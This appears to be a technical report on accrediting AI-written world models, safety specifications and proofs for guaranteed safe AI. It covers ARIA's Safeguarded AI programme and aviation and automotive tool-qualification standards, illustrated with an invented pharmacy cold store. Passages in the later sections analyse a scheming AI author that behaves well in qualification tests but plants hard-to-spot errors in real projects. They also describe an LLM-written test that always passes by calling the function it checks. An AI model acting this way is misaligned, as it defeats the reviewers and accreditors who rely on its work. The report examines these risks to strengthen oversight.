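# Accrediting world models and safety specifications built by AI systems

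## What would be accredited, and why would AI systems write it?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. Developers today mostly test a system on many inputs and fix the dangerous behaviour they find, but they cannot try every input, so they can miss faults. A mathematical proof can cover every case that somebody has described in mathematics, but describing the cases takes a lot of work for a system that acts in the physical world. Some research programmes intend AI systems to do much of this work, writing the model of the surroundings, the statement of what counts as safe, and the proof.

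Somebody would then have to decide whether to rely on the result. Accreditation is the official decision that a particular artefact, such as a model or a specification, is acceptable for a stated use. As far as public records show, no authority has accredited a model or specification that an AI system wrote for a guarantee of this kind. Engineers have established practice for models and tools that people wrote, but so far there are mostly proposals for AI-written ones.

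### The three parts of a guarantee

The name and the general design come from the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The design has three parts, which are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's environment behaves and responds to the system's actions. The safety specification formally states, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI system against both and produces a quantitative guarantee.

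The strongest form of the guarantee is a proof certificate, a record that lets a simple program, the proof checker, confirm that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The checker's trusted core is called the kernel. When a full proof is not feasible, the paper also allows a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on the correct value as computation increases.

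A world model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a verifier can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a controller never sends a certain command. To prove that nobody gets hurt, it also needs a description of what the command does. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, they want it to err on the side of caution by being a sound over-approximation, which allows every behaviour the real system can show and possibly others. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, their co-author Nora Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model can be accurate, as a safety proof requires, without being exact.

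A proof certificate gives a guarantee only relative to the world model. It does not establish that the model describes the world, or that the specification captures what people want. Both assumptions belong to the trust base, which is everything the guarantee depends on that the proof does not establish.

### An invented cold store

A small invented example shows how much the trust base can include. A pharmacy keeps medicines in a cold store, and an AI system has written the world model, the specification and the proof for the store's cooling controller. The specification requires the temperature to stay at or below 8 °C, with probability at least 0.999 over 24 hours. In the model, heat leaks in at a rate between 0 and 0.05 °C a minute. The controller reads the thermometer once a minute and runs the cooling if the reading is 6 °C or more. The cooling removes 0.10 °C a minute.

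Suppose the store starts the day at or below 6 °C. If a reading is below 6 °C, the cooling stays off and the temperature rises by at most 0.05 °C over the next minute, so it stays below 6.05 °C. If a reading is 6 °C or more, the cooling removes 0.10 °C while at most 0.05 °C leaks in, so the temperature falls. Repeating this step for all 1,440 minutes shows that the modelled temperature never passes 6.05 °C. The specification therefore holds with probability 1 within the model, which exceeds 0.999. A proof checker would correctly accept this argument.

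The model leaves out the door. In the real store, an open door adds 0.30 °C a minute, three times what the cooling removes. With the door open, the cooling on and no other heat leaking in, a store at 6 °C warms by 0.20 °C a minute and reaches 8 °C in ten minutes. At the greatest leak, it takes eight minutes. One slow delivery is enough to spoil the medicines, even though every line of the proof is correct. The interval for the leak was a sensible precaution, but the model as a whole is not a sound over-approximation, because the real store can do something that the model rules out.

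Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case of an imperfect model. Suppose the specification covers *n* time steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the cold store, *n* is 1,440. Keeping that bound at 0.999 requires an ε of about 0.0000007 or less, or roughly one wrong minute in 2.7 years. The bound is pessimistic, since a wrong minute need not do any damage, but a model that ignores a door staff open every day is wrong far more often than that.

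### Where AI authorship falls on the paper's scales

The same paper ranks ways of making world models and specifications by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented". It uses a separate scale for each, so a number on one scale is not equivalent to the same number on the other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world sit in the training data | None |
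| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models of their own | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human domain experts audit in full | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
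| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural components standing for some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Built from parts that are all "human audited, but synthesised by AI" |
| 6 | (no such level) | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise |
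| 7 | (no such level) | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

A large language model can build a world model by writing probabilistic programs, which include random choices and simulate the system they describe when run. Dalrymple and colleagues place this method at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly the result is audited, so AI authorship alone does not fix the level. The same program counts as level 2 when people can only test it against their own models, and as level 3 once domain experts have audited all of it. Level 4 requires a proof that connects the model to physics. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a method that infers a distribution over possible theories from data, which they put at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes additional checks.

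For specifications, AI authorship is explicitly included at level 5. An AI-written, human-audited specification ranks below a comprehensive hand-written one but above a hand-written one that covers only a few tractable properties. The ranking reflects coverage as well as authorship, since a narrow specification may leave out most of what could go wrong, even if a careful engineer wrote it.

The scales rank what each approach would deliver "if successfully implemented". That condition matters a good deal to an accreditor because the scales don't estimate how often an audit succeeds. If a refrigeration engineer read the whole cold-store model, the model would nominally rise to level 3, even if the engineer didn't notice the missing door.

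### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put this design into practice is Safeguarded AI, a British programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, backs it with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, was the programme's first director.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, proposed a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that would let an autonomous AI agent act only within agreed specifications. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, would help to build it. Some would construct a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and define specifications on top of it. Others would search for proofs, and a further training process would turn a frontier model into a controller that is easier to verify. The world models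 would serve as the "root of trust" for the whole certification, so Dalrymple wrote that they "must be audited by teams of humans", in a language that people can read and that formal methods can process.

Dalrymple did not want people to write all of that content by hand. He cited the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who holds that the world is endlessly complex and that designers should build in methods for capturing that complexity, rather than the content itself. Dalrymple expected AI "copilots" to develop the models with human domain experts, under the experts' supervision, and he aimed at world-model levels 2 to 4. One strand of the work would develop ways for affected groups to agree on acceptable risks and make go/no-go decisions about deployments. That strand is the part of the plan closest to accreditation.

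The early funding followed this outline. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice described a £14.2 million call for the software platform and its user interfaces, and gave AI assistants that help write and review world models and specifications as one example. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams across the UK would work in the applications part of the programme.

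The programme changed course that November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the preceding twelve months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single institution to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple now thought it more likely than not that he would select no team for the main phase of that award, because he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive anyway. ARIA stopped the selection and put the £18 million into the tools.

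This affects accreditation as well as the budget. Under the 2024 plan, the specialised AI systems were to come from one UK-based institution with strong cybersecurity and a board to govern releases. An accreditor might have asked that institution how it had trained them. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director and, in a public letter inviting applications, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), urged teams to use whatever AI and tooling they could get. The AI author is therefore now likely to be a general-purpose commercial model, and the people who assess its work may learn little about how the developer made the model.

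Ammann published a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She wrote that the programme had changed course because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Her conclusion about what to trust is close to the 2024 one. As AI systems search for proofs on a larger scale, she wrote, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to understand and audit those artefacts carefully. The world model is one of these assumptions. Machines can check a proof easily, so the remaining doubt is about the parts they cannot check in the same way.

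The programme's money now goes mainly to tools and cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA has dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but the first round will run to its scheduled end. One team in that round has interviewed more than 80 professionals in pharmaceutical supply and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* page also describes theoretical work on modelling languages for "teams of humans – and, later, AI systems". The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices among the later targets. AI-written models of physical systems like the cold store remain an ambition, and ARIA plans no large demonstration of them for now.

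Cybersecurity is an easier place to begin because the relevant world is smaller. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, argues that an attack surface of code on hardware, reachable over a network, is bounded and can in principle be described completely. ARIA gets that boundary by leaving out social engineering, misconfiguration, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels, all of which it acknowledges are real. These omissions are like the door of the cold store, except that ARIA has written them down.

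### The case for an AI author

The two arguments for having AI systems do the writing are the size of the task and the time it takes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers can write a world model by hand when the environment is known or controllable, as for an aircraft controller, and they think doing so gives the best understanding of the model's assumptions and limits. But they doubt that people could write a sufficiently accurate model unaided for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Anyone who wants a guarantee in those settings therefore needs an AI system to produce at least part of the model.

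The argument from time rests on how slow formal verification has been. Verifying seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA, or about 340 lines per person-year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA contrasts these figures with results from a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which off-the-shelf language models had to write both code and a proof that the code was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus (for programs in Rust) and 27% in Lean. Ammann adds that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

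These figures are good evidence about code and proofs, but weak evidence about the specifications and world models that concern an accreditor most. In the benchmark, the language models received the specification and filled in the rest, so their success rate does not measure how often an AI system would write the right specification for a real store, let alone the right model of one. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, grants that AI progress will help with theorem proving but objects that many of the hardest problems arise earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann does not really dispute where the difficulty lies, and writes in her 2026 letter that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

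ARIA states the optimistic case as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI." This is well founded for proofs, because a small program called a kernel can check each step regardless of who or what found it. If the kernel is sound, an invalid proof fails even if the AI system guessed, searched at random or tried to deceive. But nobody has a kernel for world models. No small program can determine from the cold-store model alone that the building has a door. ARIA acknowledges in the same call that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attack paths, and assumptions may fail in deployment, so it pays for an independent team of attackers.

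### Why Ammann would not automate world modelling fully

"Of course, we don't want to fully automate world modelling," Ammann writes in her response to critics. Under full automation, the guarantee would be exposed to an AI author's ordinary mistakes and also to its misalignment, which means that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the worst case it schemes, hiding those aims while it appears to cooperate. Mistakes and deliberate errors are hard to tell apart in the finished model. If a model of a cold store omits the door, it looks the same whether the AI overlooked the door or left it out on purpose.

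Her alternative is for developers to train narrow AI assistants that are highly proficient in the modelling language, and for human experts to write the models with their help. An assistant could draft a part on instruction, suggest edits, or search for consequences of the current model that are likely to surprise the expert. For the cold store, it might display a simulated delivery day on which the temperature never jumps, and a pharmacist would probably find that odd and ask why. Humans should ideally be able to audit the finished model completely, and the process as a whole should introduce no new risks.

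The argument is sound as far as it goes, but its strength depends on how much of the writing people still do. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann describes fleets of AI agents that produce formal artefacts and a small human team that steers and audits them. She includes methods for exposing hidden assumptions to those auditors among the things the programme would like to see developed. When a fleet drafts nearly everything, the experts mostly read rather than write, and how far the process differs from full automation depends on how well they read. Ammann notes that the benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. The proof checker removes that dependence for proofs, but some of it remains for world models and specifications.

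### Verification, validation, qualification and accreditation

Engineers distinguish several kinds of checking, and the cold store does not pass them all. Verification means checking that an artefact meets its stated requirements. The controller passes, since the proof shows that it keeps the modelled temperature below the limit. Validation means checking that the requirements or the model match what people need and how the world behaves. The world model fails validation, which a week of thermometer readings from the real store would probably reveal. The specification needs validation too. If one of the medicines spoils at 7 °C, a limit of 8 °C is the wrong requirement, even if the controller always keeps the temperature below it.

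Tool qualification is the process in safety standards for showing that a software tool is dependable enough for people to use its output without fully checking it. The standards require more evidence when an undetected error could do more harm. For the cold store, qualification would mean showing that the AI author is dependable enough that nobody needs to examine every model it writes.

Accreditation is the final decision, and the word has two established meanings. In conformity assessment, the field of testing laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, an accreditation body recognises an organisation as competent to do a certain kind of work. This accreditation applies to a laboratory, for example, rather than to the products it tests. In simulation practice, notably in defence, the responsible authority accredits a model by officially deciding that a specific version is acceptable for a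 particular purpose. The rest of this report uses the simulation meaning and extends it to specifications and proofs. In practice, an authority could base its decision about a model on checks done by an organisation accredited in the first sense.

An accreditation decision in the simulation sense is always about a particular use. Suppose a haulier wants to apply the cold-store model to a sealed container that has the same insulation and cooling and stays shut for the 24-hour journey. The door missing from the model no longer matters, so an authority that had measured the leak and the cooling rate could reasonably accredit the model for the container, though it would have to refuse it for the pharmacy.

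## Can conventional tool qualification apply to the AI author?

Standards for safety-critical engineering offer two ways to justify relying on a software tool's output. Engineers can check the output thoroughly enough to catch the tool's errors, or they can qualify the tool in advance. Avionics developers, for instance, rarely qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program and those tests would expose a bad translation. They do use qualified code generators, because qualification spares them from reviewing the generated code line by line.

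In September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extended this choice to AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors. It wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). If an organisation relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants the organisation to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The realistic route for an AI author depends on what it writes.

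### How the standards decide which tools need qualification

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts tools by three criteria, and its companion DO-330 sets out what the developer must then do. A tool meets criterion 1 if its output becomes part of the airborne software and so could insert an error. It meets criterion 3 if the worst it could do is fail to detect an error, as with a program that runs tests. Criterion 2 covers a checking tool whose results the developer also uses to justify skipping some other check or development step. The criterion and the severity of a possible failure determine which of five tool qualification levels applies, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A code generator for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft needs TQL-1, which is about as demanding as the rules for the flight software itself. A criterion 3 tool needs only TQL-5,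 which requires its user to show that it does what the project needs.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades each use of a tool on impact and on error detection. The impact class is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor let one go undetected, and TI2 otherwise. The detection class is TD1 if engineers have high confidence that they would prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if their confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. The two classes together give a tool confidence level, or TCL. Despite the name, a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence. A tool rated TI1, or TI2 with TD1, is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3, the most demanding level.

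IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts software tools into three classes. T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the running software. T2 tools test or verify that software, so they may miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, contribute to the running software directly or indirectly, and users need evidence that these tools conform to their specifications.

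The committees that wrote these standards did not have an AI author in mind, and two of the schemes fit one badly. IEC 61508's examples of T1 tools include those that support the writing of requirements but generate no code. An AI system that writes a safety specification matches that description, so a literal reader could put it in the same class as a text editor. Under DO-178C, a world model never becomes part of the airborne software, so its author would fall outside criterion 1 and need TQL-4 or TQL-5 at most, even though a bad world model can undermine the whole guarantee. An authority would be unwise to accept either reading, because the committees chose those classes when people wrote the requirements and the tool only stored them. ISO 26262 suits the AI author better because its detection class depends on who would catch an error in the particular use.

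### The same AI author in three uses

This section uses the ISO 26262 scheme to grade the AI author in the pharmacy cold-store example three times. The standard was written for road vehicles, and no standards body has published such a grading, so these grades follow the standard's logic but don't carry its authority.

| What the AI system writes | How an error could do harm | What would catch the error | Result |
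|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A false proof clears a controller that breaks the limit (TI2) | The proof checker tests every step (TD1) | TCL1, no qualification |
| Safety specification | A wrong limit lets medicines spoil (TI2) | Only people who know the medicines (TD3 unless their review is strong) | TCL3 |
| World model | A missing door hides a way for the store to warm up (TI2) | Only people who know the store, or measurements in it (TD3 unless these are strong) | TCL3 |

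Suppose somebody changes the controller so that it starts cooling only at 8 °C, and the AI author writes a proof that the temperature still never exceeds 8 °C. The claim is false, because a reading of 7.99 °C would leave the cooling off, and a leak of 0.05 °C over the next minute would take the store to 8.04 °C. Any proof of the claim must contain an invalid step, so a sound checker rejects it, however unreliable the AI author is.

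This shifts the burden of qualification to the checker. A fault in its kernel could let a false proof through, and later steps might not catch it. By the same logic, the checker is a TI2 tool with poor detection, and it needs qualification unless a second, independent checker repeats the work. Qualifying a checker is much easier than qualifying a language model, since a kernel is a small, fixed program and logicians can define exactly which proofs it should accept.

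The proof checker can't detect a door missing from the world model, or a specified limit of 8 °C for a medicine that spoils at 7 °C. No other automated step will reject these errors either, so the AI system needs the most demanding kind of qualification to write models and specifications, even though it needed none to write proofs.

The accreditor can change that result by adding checks. ISO 26262 lets engineers count later process steps when judging detection, provided those steps catch errors systematically. A pharmacist could compare the temperature limit with the manufacturer's storage instructions for every medicine, which would catch the 7 °C mistake almost every time. The comparison would not reveal a missing requirement, such as what the controller must do after a power cut. The detection class can therefore differ between kinds of error within one specification, and the accreditor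 has to grade by the kind that is hardest to catch.

Let *p* be the share of artefacts in which the AI author makes a serious error, and *d* the share of those errors that later checks catch. The share of artefacts that go into use with a serious error is then *p*(1 − *d*). Qualification provides evidence that *p* is small, while verification of the output makes *d* large. To take invented numbers, if the author errs in 1 artefact in 20 and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 1 artefact in 100 goes into use with a serious error. To reduce that to 1 in 1,000, either the reviewers would have to catch 98% of the errors, or the author's error rate would have to fall to 1 in 200. For proofs, *d* is so close to 1 that *p* hardly matters. ISO 26262 makes the same trade between tool errors and their detection, but uses grades instead of numbers.

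The value of *d* also depends on whether the check is independent. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example in which a large language model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so it always passes, though it looks like an ordinary test. Similarly, if the AI author wrote a simulator to validate its own world model of the cold store, the simulator might also leave out the door, and the two would agree.

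### What an ordinary tool has to go through

To qualify even a modest tool under DO-330, the user has to write tool operational requirements, which state what the tool must do in the project. The user also has to fix the tool's exact version and settings, test it against the requirements in the environment where it will run, and record known problems. At the higher qualification levels, the tool's developer must supply evidence about how it built the tool.

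NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes what tool qualification involves for tools fairly close to a proof checker. An aviation standard, DO-333, had made it possible to use formal methods as certification evidence, but hardly anyone had qualified a formal-methods tool. NASA's Langley Research Center, encouraged by the Federal Aviation Administration, therefore funded a study from 2014 to 2016, led by Kestrel Technology with researchers from Honeywell and a third company. The team examined theoretical soundness problems that could affect qualification in three categories of tool. They then simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, which explores the states a Java program can reach, and CodeHawk, which analyses programs without running them.

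The team spent part of the two years working out how to qualify such tools, and NASA published the resulting documents for others to reuse, so the two years are not a fair estimate of the time one tool would need. But these cases were favourable because both tools are conventional programs with a mathematical account of what a correct answer would be. The researchers also studied chains of formal-methods tools and ways to reduce the risks of such chains. This work is directly relevant to guaranteed safe AI, where one program may write a model, another may translate it into a prover's language, and a third may check the proof. A mistranslation would leave a valid proof about the wrong model.

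### Why a large language model is harder to qualify

Practitioners who have considered qualifying language models mostly say that it cannot be done yet. Seres, who works for a German company that sells AI-based process assurance, wrote in September 2025 that DO-330 qualification is "currently not feasible for LLMs". In *AI-Based Tooling*, presented at a workshop in June, Charrier (2026) similarly concluded that people must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Charrier is an engineer at Wind River, which makes operating systems for embedded devices. Both sources are slide presentations that state objections without testing them, and Seres's company benefits if customers need another route. Language models have improved considerably since Seres's presentation, but most of the objections do not depend on how capable the model is. Engineering can do much more about some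 of these objections than others.

Variable output is the easiest problem to deal with. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, points out that identical inputs may therefore give different outputs, which defeats the usual method of repeating a test. Charrier likewise objects that AI results are "always an approximation (probabilistic)". An operator can make the choice repeatable by having the software always take the most probable word, or by fixing the seed of the random-number generator. The operator must also hold the hardware and software constant, because small rounding differences can change which word is picked when the choice is close. The same input should then give the same output every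 time.

Besides, a project needs the AI author to write the world model only once. After that, the model is an ordinary file that doesn't change when people open it. The variation weakens the evidence from tests of the author but doesn't affect the finished model. Repeatability also achieves less than it may appear to. With fixed settings, an AI author might include the door whenever the prompt mentions "deliveries" and omit it whenever the prompt mentions "incoming stock". Engineers can extrapolate from a compiler's tests because they know its structure and have a definition of the programming language. They have much less basis for extrapolating from one prompt to another.

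Frequent version changes are also manageable, but they create extra work. Zietsman, drawing on Pothon and colleagues, explains when a tool must be qualified again under DO-330. A project may reuse the tool freely if the version, the environment and the operational requirements all stay the same. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant analyses the impact to determine which earlier evidence still holds. For a compiler, the developers can list the parts they altered and rerun the relevant tests. Retraining a language model can change nearly all of its numerical weights, and nobody could tell from a list of those changes whether the model has become worse at noticing doors. After the impact analysis, the applicant would probably have to renew all the evidence.

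The remedy is to freeze the AI author, including its weights, its standing instructions and any documents or programs it can consult. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but the provider of a hosted commercial model decides how long each version stays available. Ammann has urged Safeguarded AI's teams to use whatever AI they can get. Freezing also means staying with an older model while better ones come out. A project might reasonably prefer a newer, unqualified author and spend the money on checks instead.

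Freezing the AI author does not supply the missing requirements. A compiler's operational requirements can refer to the definition of its language. For an AI that writes a world model, the requirement would be something like "the model includes everything that can affect the temperature of the store". To test the AI against it, someone must already know everything that can affect the temperature, and a person who knows that could have written the model. EASA notes in its conference paper that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements. Zietsman quotes an earlier report on neural networks in aviation, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

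Narrowing the task removes part of this obstacle. A developer can require that every model parses correctly, uses consistent units and gives a source for each number, and can test all of that automatically. Seres goes further and proposes separate models for specific use cases, with verification for each. An AI system that wrote only thermal models of cold stores could have a fairly complete list of requirements, covering doors, defrosting, power cuts and warm stock. But people would have to work out what belongs on that list, which is the hard part, so the AI author would spare them some of the writing but much less of the thinking. Nobody has such a list for the less familiar settings in which Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an adequate model unaided.

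Statistics could replace some of the missing requirements. Suppose an authority would accept an AI author that makes a serious error in at most 1 world model in 1,000. If the author makes no serious error in *n* independent test tasks, 95% confidence in that rate requires (1 − 0.001)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 3,000 tasks. One serious error during the test raises the number to about 4,700. Somebody must also establish the right answer to every task, and at one working day each, 3,000 answers would take about 14 person-years. The result would hold only for tasks like those in the test, and a new version of the author would need a new test. An industry that builds thousands of similar cold stores might find this worthwhile, but the method would not work for a model of a national power grid because there are not 3,000 comparable grids to test on.

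ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 also accept a history of successful use as part of the evidence. This works for tools whose errors are easy to notice, such as a compiler, because bad code tends to cause crashes that users report. If an AI author leaves a rare hazard out of a world model, nothing happens until the hazard occurs, and even then someone has to trace the damage back to the model. A long record without complaints could mean that the models were good or that the omitted hazards were rare.

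Another gap is that the AI author's failures may go unexplained. When a conventional tool goes wrong, its developer can usually find the faulty lines, work out which other inputs they affect and warn users to avoid those inputs. The tool can then stay in service with that restriction. Charrier asks whether anyone can explain an AI system's decision path or estimate how many errors of each kind it will make. Seres mentions local explanations, which indicate the parts of an input that influenced a particular output. These may help an engineer see why the AI author left out this door, but they do not establish which other hazards it would leave out, so the developer cannot write a restriction that a user could follow. Fixing the weights and sampling makes a failure reproducible but does not explain it. Better methods of inspecting models may narrow the gap.

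The last obstacle is that the standards' methods assume a tool errs without intent and so behaves in tests as it will in use. Ordinary tools can contain deliberate flaws too. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could contain a hidden back door that no reading of its source code would reveal. But a person has to plant such a flaw, and developers can guard against that by controlling access to the tool. A misaligned AI author might produce flawed work without anyone tampering with it. If it could tell a qualification test from a real project, it might do well in the test and place errors in the project where reviewers are unlikely to look. Both *p* and *d* would then be worse in practice than in the tests.

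Seres bases this concern on experiments in which language models deceived people. Those experiments put models in situations where deceit would serve a goal, so they are evidence that models can deceive, but little evidence of how often an AI author would do so in engineering work. Still, qualification has no good way to address the concern. Developers can hide test tasks among real ones, but they cannot easily show that no telltale cue remains. Freezing the weights would preserve any hidden aim. The concern does not apply only when the AI is used to write proofs, because the checker verifies them.

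### Where regulators and standards bodies stand in late 2026

EASA's statement that fully verified output may need no qualification is the clearest official position so far, but it comes from a conference paper and is not binding. It also leaves open what "fully" would mean for a world model. An engineer can fully verify a proof or a table of unit conversions, but fully verifying a world model would mean establishing that nothing relevant is missing. If EASA applied "fully" strictly, the exemption would cover AI-written proofs but few AI-written world models.

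EASA's formal rules for AI are not yet final. The agency published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The comment period closed in March, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. The first proposal excludes AI verification tools that lack independent human checks, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary on a drone website. If the summary is right, an AI system that validated another system's world model without such checks could not be approved under that proposal.

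In June, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation to the earlier guidance. Comments are due by 12 August, and a consolidation phase follows. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the opening chapters, reports that the concept paper covers large language models and that EASA would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on how critical their function is. EASA does not seem likely to settle the question of tools in this paper. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* showed "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand from the rulemaking and the concept paper, in a phase that lasts until 2027.

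The industry standard for machine learning in aviation is also late. The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983. An older EUROCAE page gave a target of 31 December 2025. EUROCAE put a draft out for comment in August 2025 through its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), when the joint committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and some supporting reports are due in mid-2027. The standard would not help an AI author much even if it were published on time. Its title refers to aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning", which describes a learned component in an aircraft or a control tower. A language model that writes a specification during development does not fit that description, because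 it never becomes part of the equipment.

The draft closest to this question is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a planned technical specification (number 22440) that is not specific to one industry. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, the slides from Charrier's workshop, refers to an Appendix C on "AI Tool Classification and Qualification". An ISO/IEC (2024) technical report of the same title as the specification already covered using AI systems to design and develop safety functions. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 2 of the new document from the German standards body DIN, adds their use in verification. That wording appears broad enough to include writing specifications and world models. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. The appendix has no force until ISO and IEC publish the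 specification, and a technical specification carries less weight than a full international standard.

In the meantime, a developer who uses an AI author has to rely on checking its output. Seres advises labelling everything an AI system has produced and recording whether anyone has reviewed it, so that an unreviewed requirement cannot pass for one that an engineer wrote. EASA warns in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that people may trust a system too much or too little. Zietsman suggests applying aviation's rules to the written instructions that govern an AI system, since these are fixed documents even when the system's behaviour varies. He presents this as an analogy and uses it to promote his own framework, but the reasoning suits a world model rather well. An accreditor who doesn't know how the AI author works can still require a source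 for every assumption in the cold-store model, have someone other than its author review it, and withdraw acceptance when the pharmacy installs a second door.

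## Can a proof be trusted if an AI system found it?

An accreditor can rely on a formal proof without trusting the AI system that found it, if a sound checker accepts the proof and the theorem it proves is the one people agreed on. The accreditor needs to confirm both conditions, because in 2025 and 2026 AI systems helped produce several proofs that passed standard checks without proving what they appeared to prove.

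### Why finding and checking can be separated

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but anyone given 83 and 97 can quickly multiply them to confirm the answer. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a careful mathematician or a lucky guess. A certifying algorithm returns this kind of evidence with each answer, so its user has to trust only the checking step.

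Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to software from strangers. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The recipient's computer checks the proof before it runs the program. The supplier has the hard job of finding the proof, and gains nothing by sending a false one because the check would reject it.

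Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs, divide the work in the same way. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to one such system, users can ignore possible bugs in the search for a proof and rely on a relatively small kernel that checks the result. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code, although kernels for richer languages are larger. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserve level 10 for proofs that people can read and check themselves. For formal proofs they consider level 9 sufficient, because people need to understand only the checker. An AI-written proof can therefore be acceptable even if it is too long for anyone to read.

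### Checking the 6.05 °C bound

Suppose the AI author submits a certificate for the claim that no reading in the cold-store model ever exceeds 6.05 °C. Let *T* be one reading, *T′* the next, and *h* the heat that leaks in between them, so that *T′* = *T* + *h* with the cooling off and *T′* = *T* + *h* − 0.10 with it on. The certificate turns the earlier minute-by-minute argument into three short proofs:

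1. At the start, *T* is at most 6, so it is at most 6.05.
2. With the cooling off, *T* is below 6 and *h* is at most 0.05, so *T′* is below 6.05.
3. With the cooling on, *T* is at most 6.05 and *h* is at most 0.05, so *T′* is at most 6.05 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 6.00.

The kernel confirms that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, such as adding the same number to both sides of an inequality. It then checks the single use of induction that covers all 1,440 minutes. Induction is the rule that a property always holds if it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The last line is the inequality 6.05 < 8, so the specification holds, and the kernel accepts the proof.

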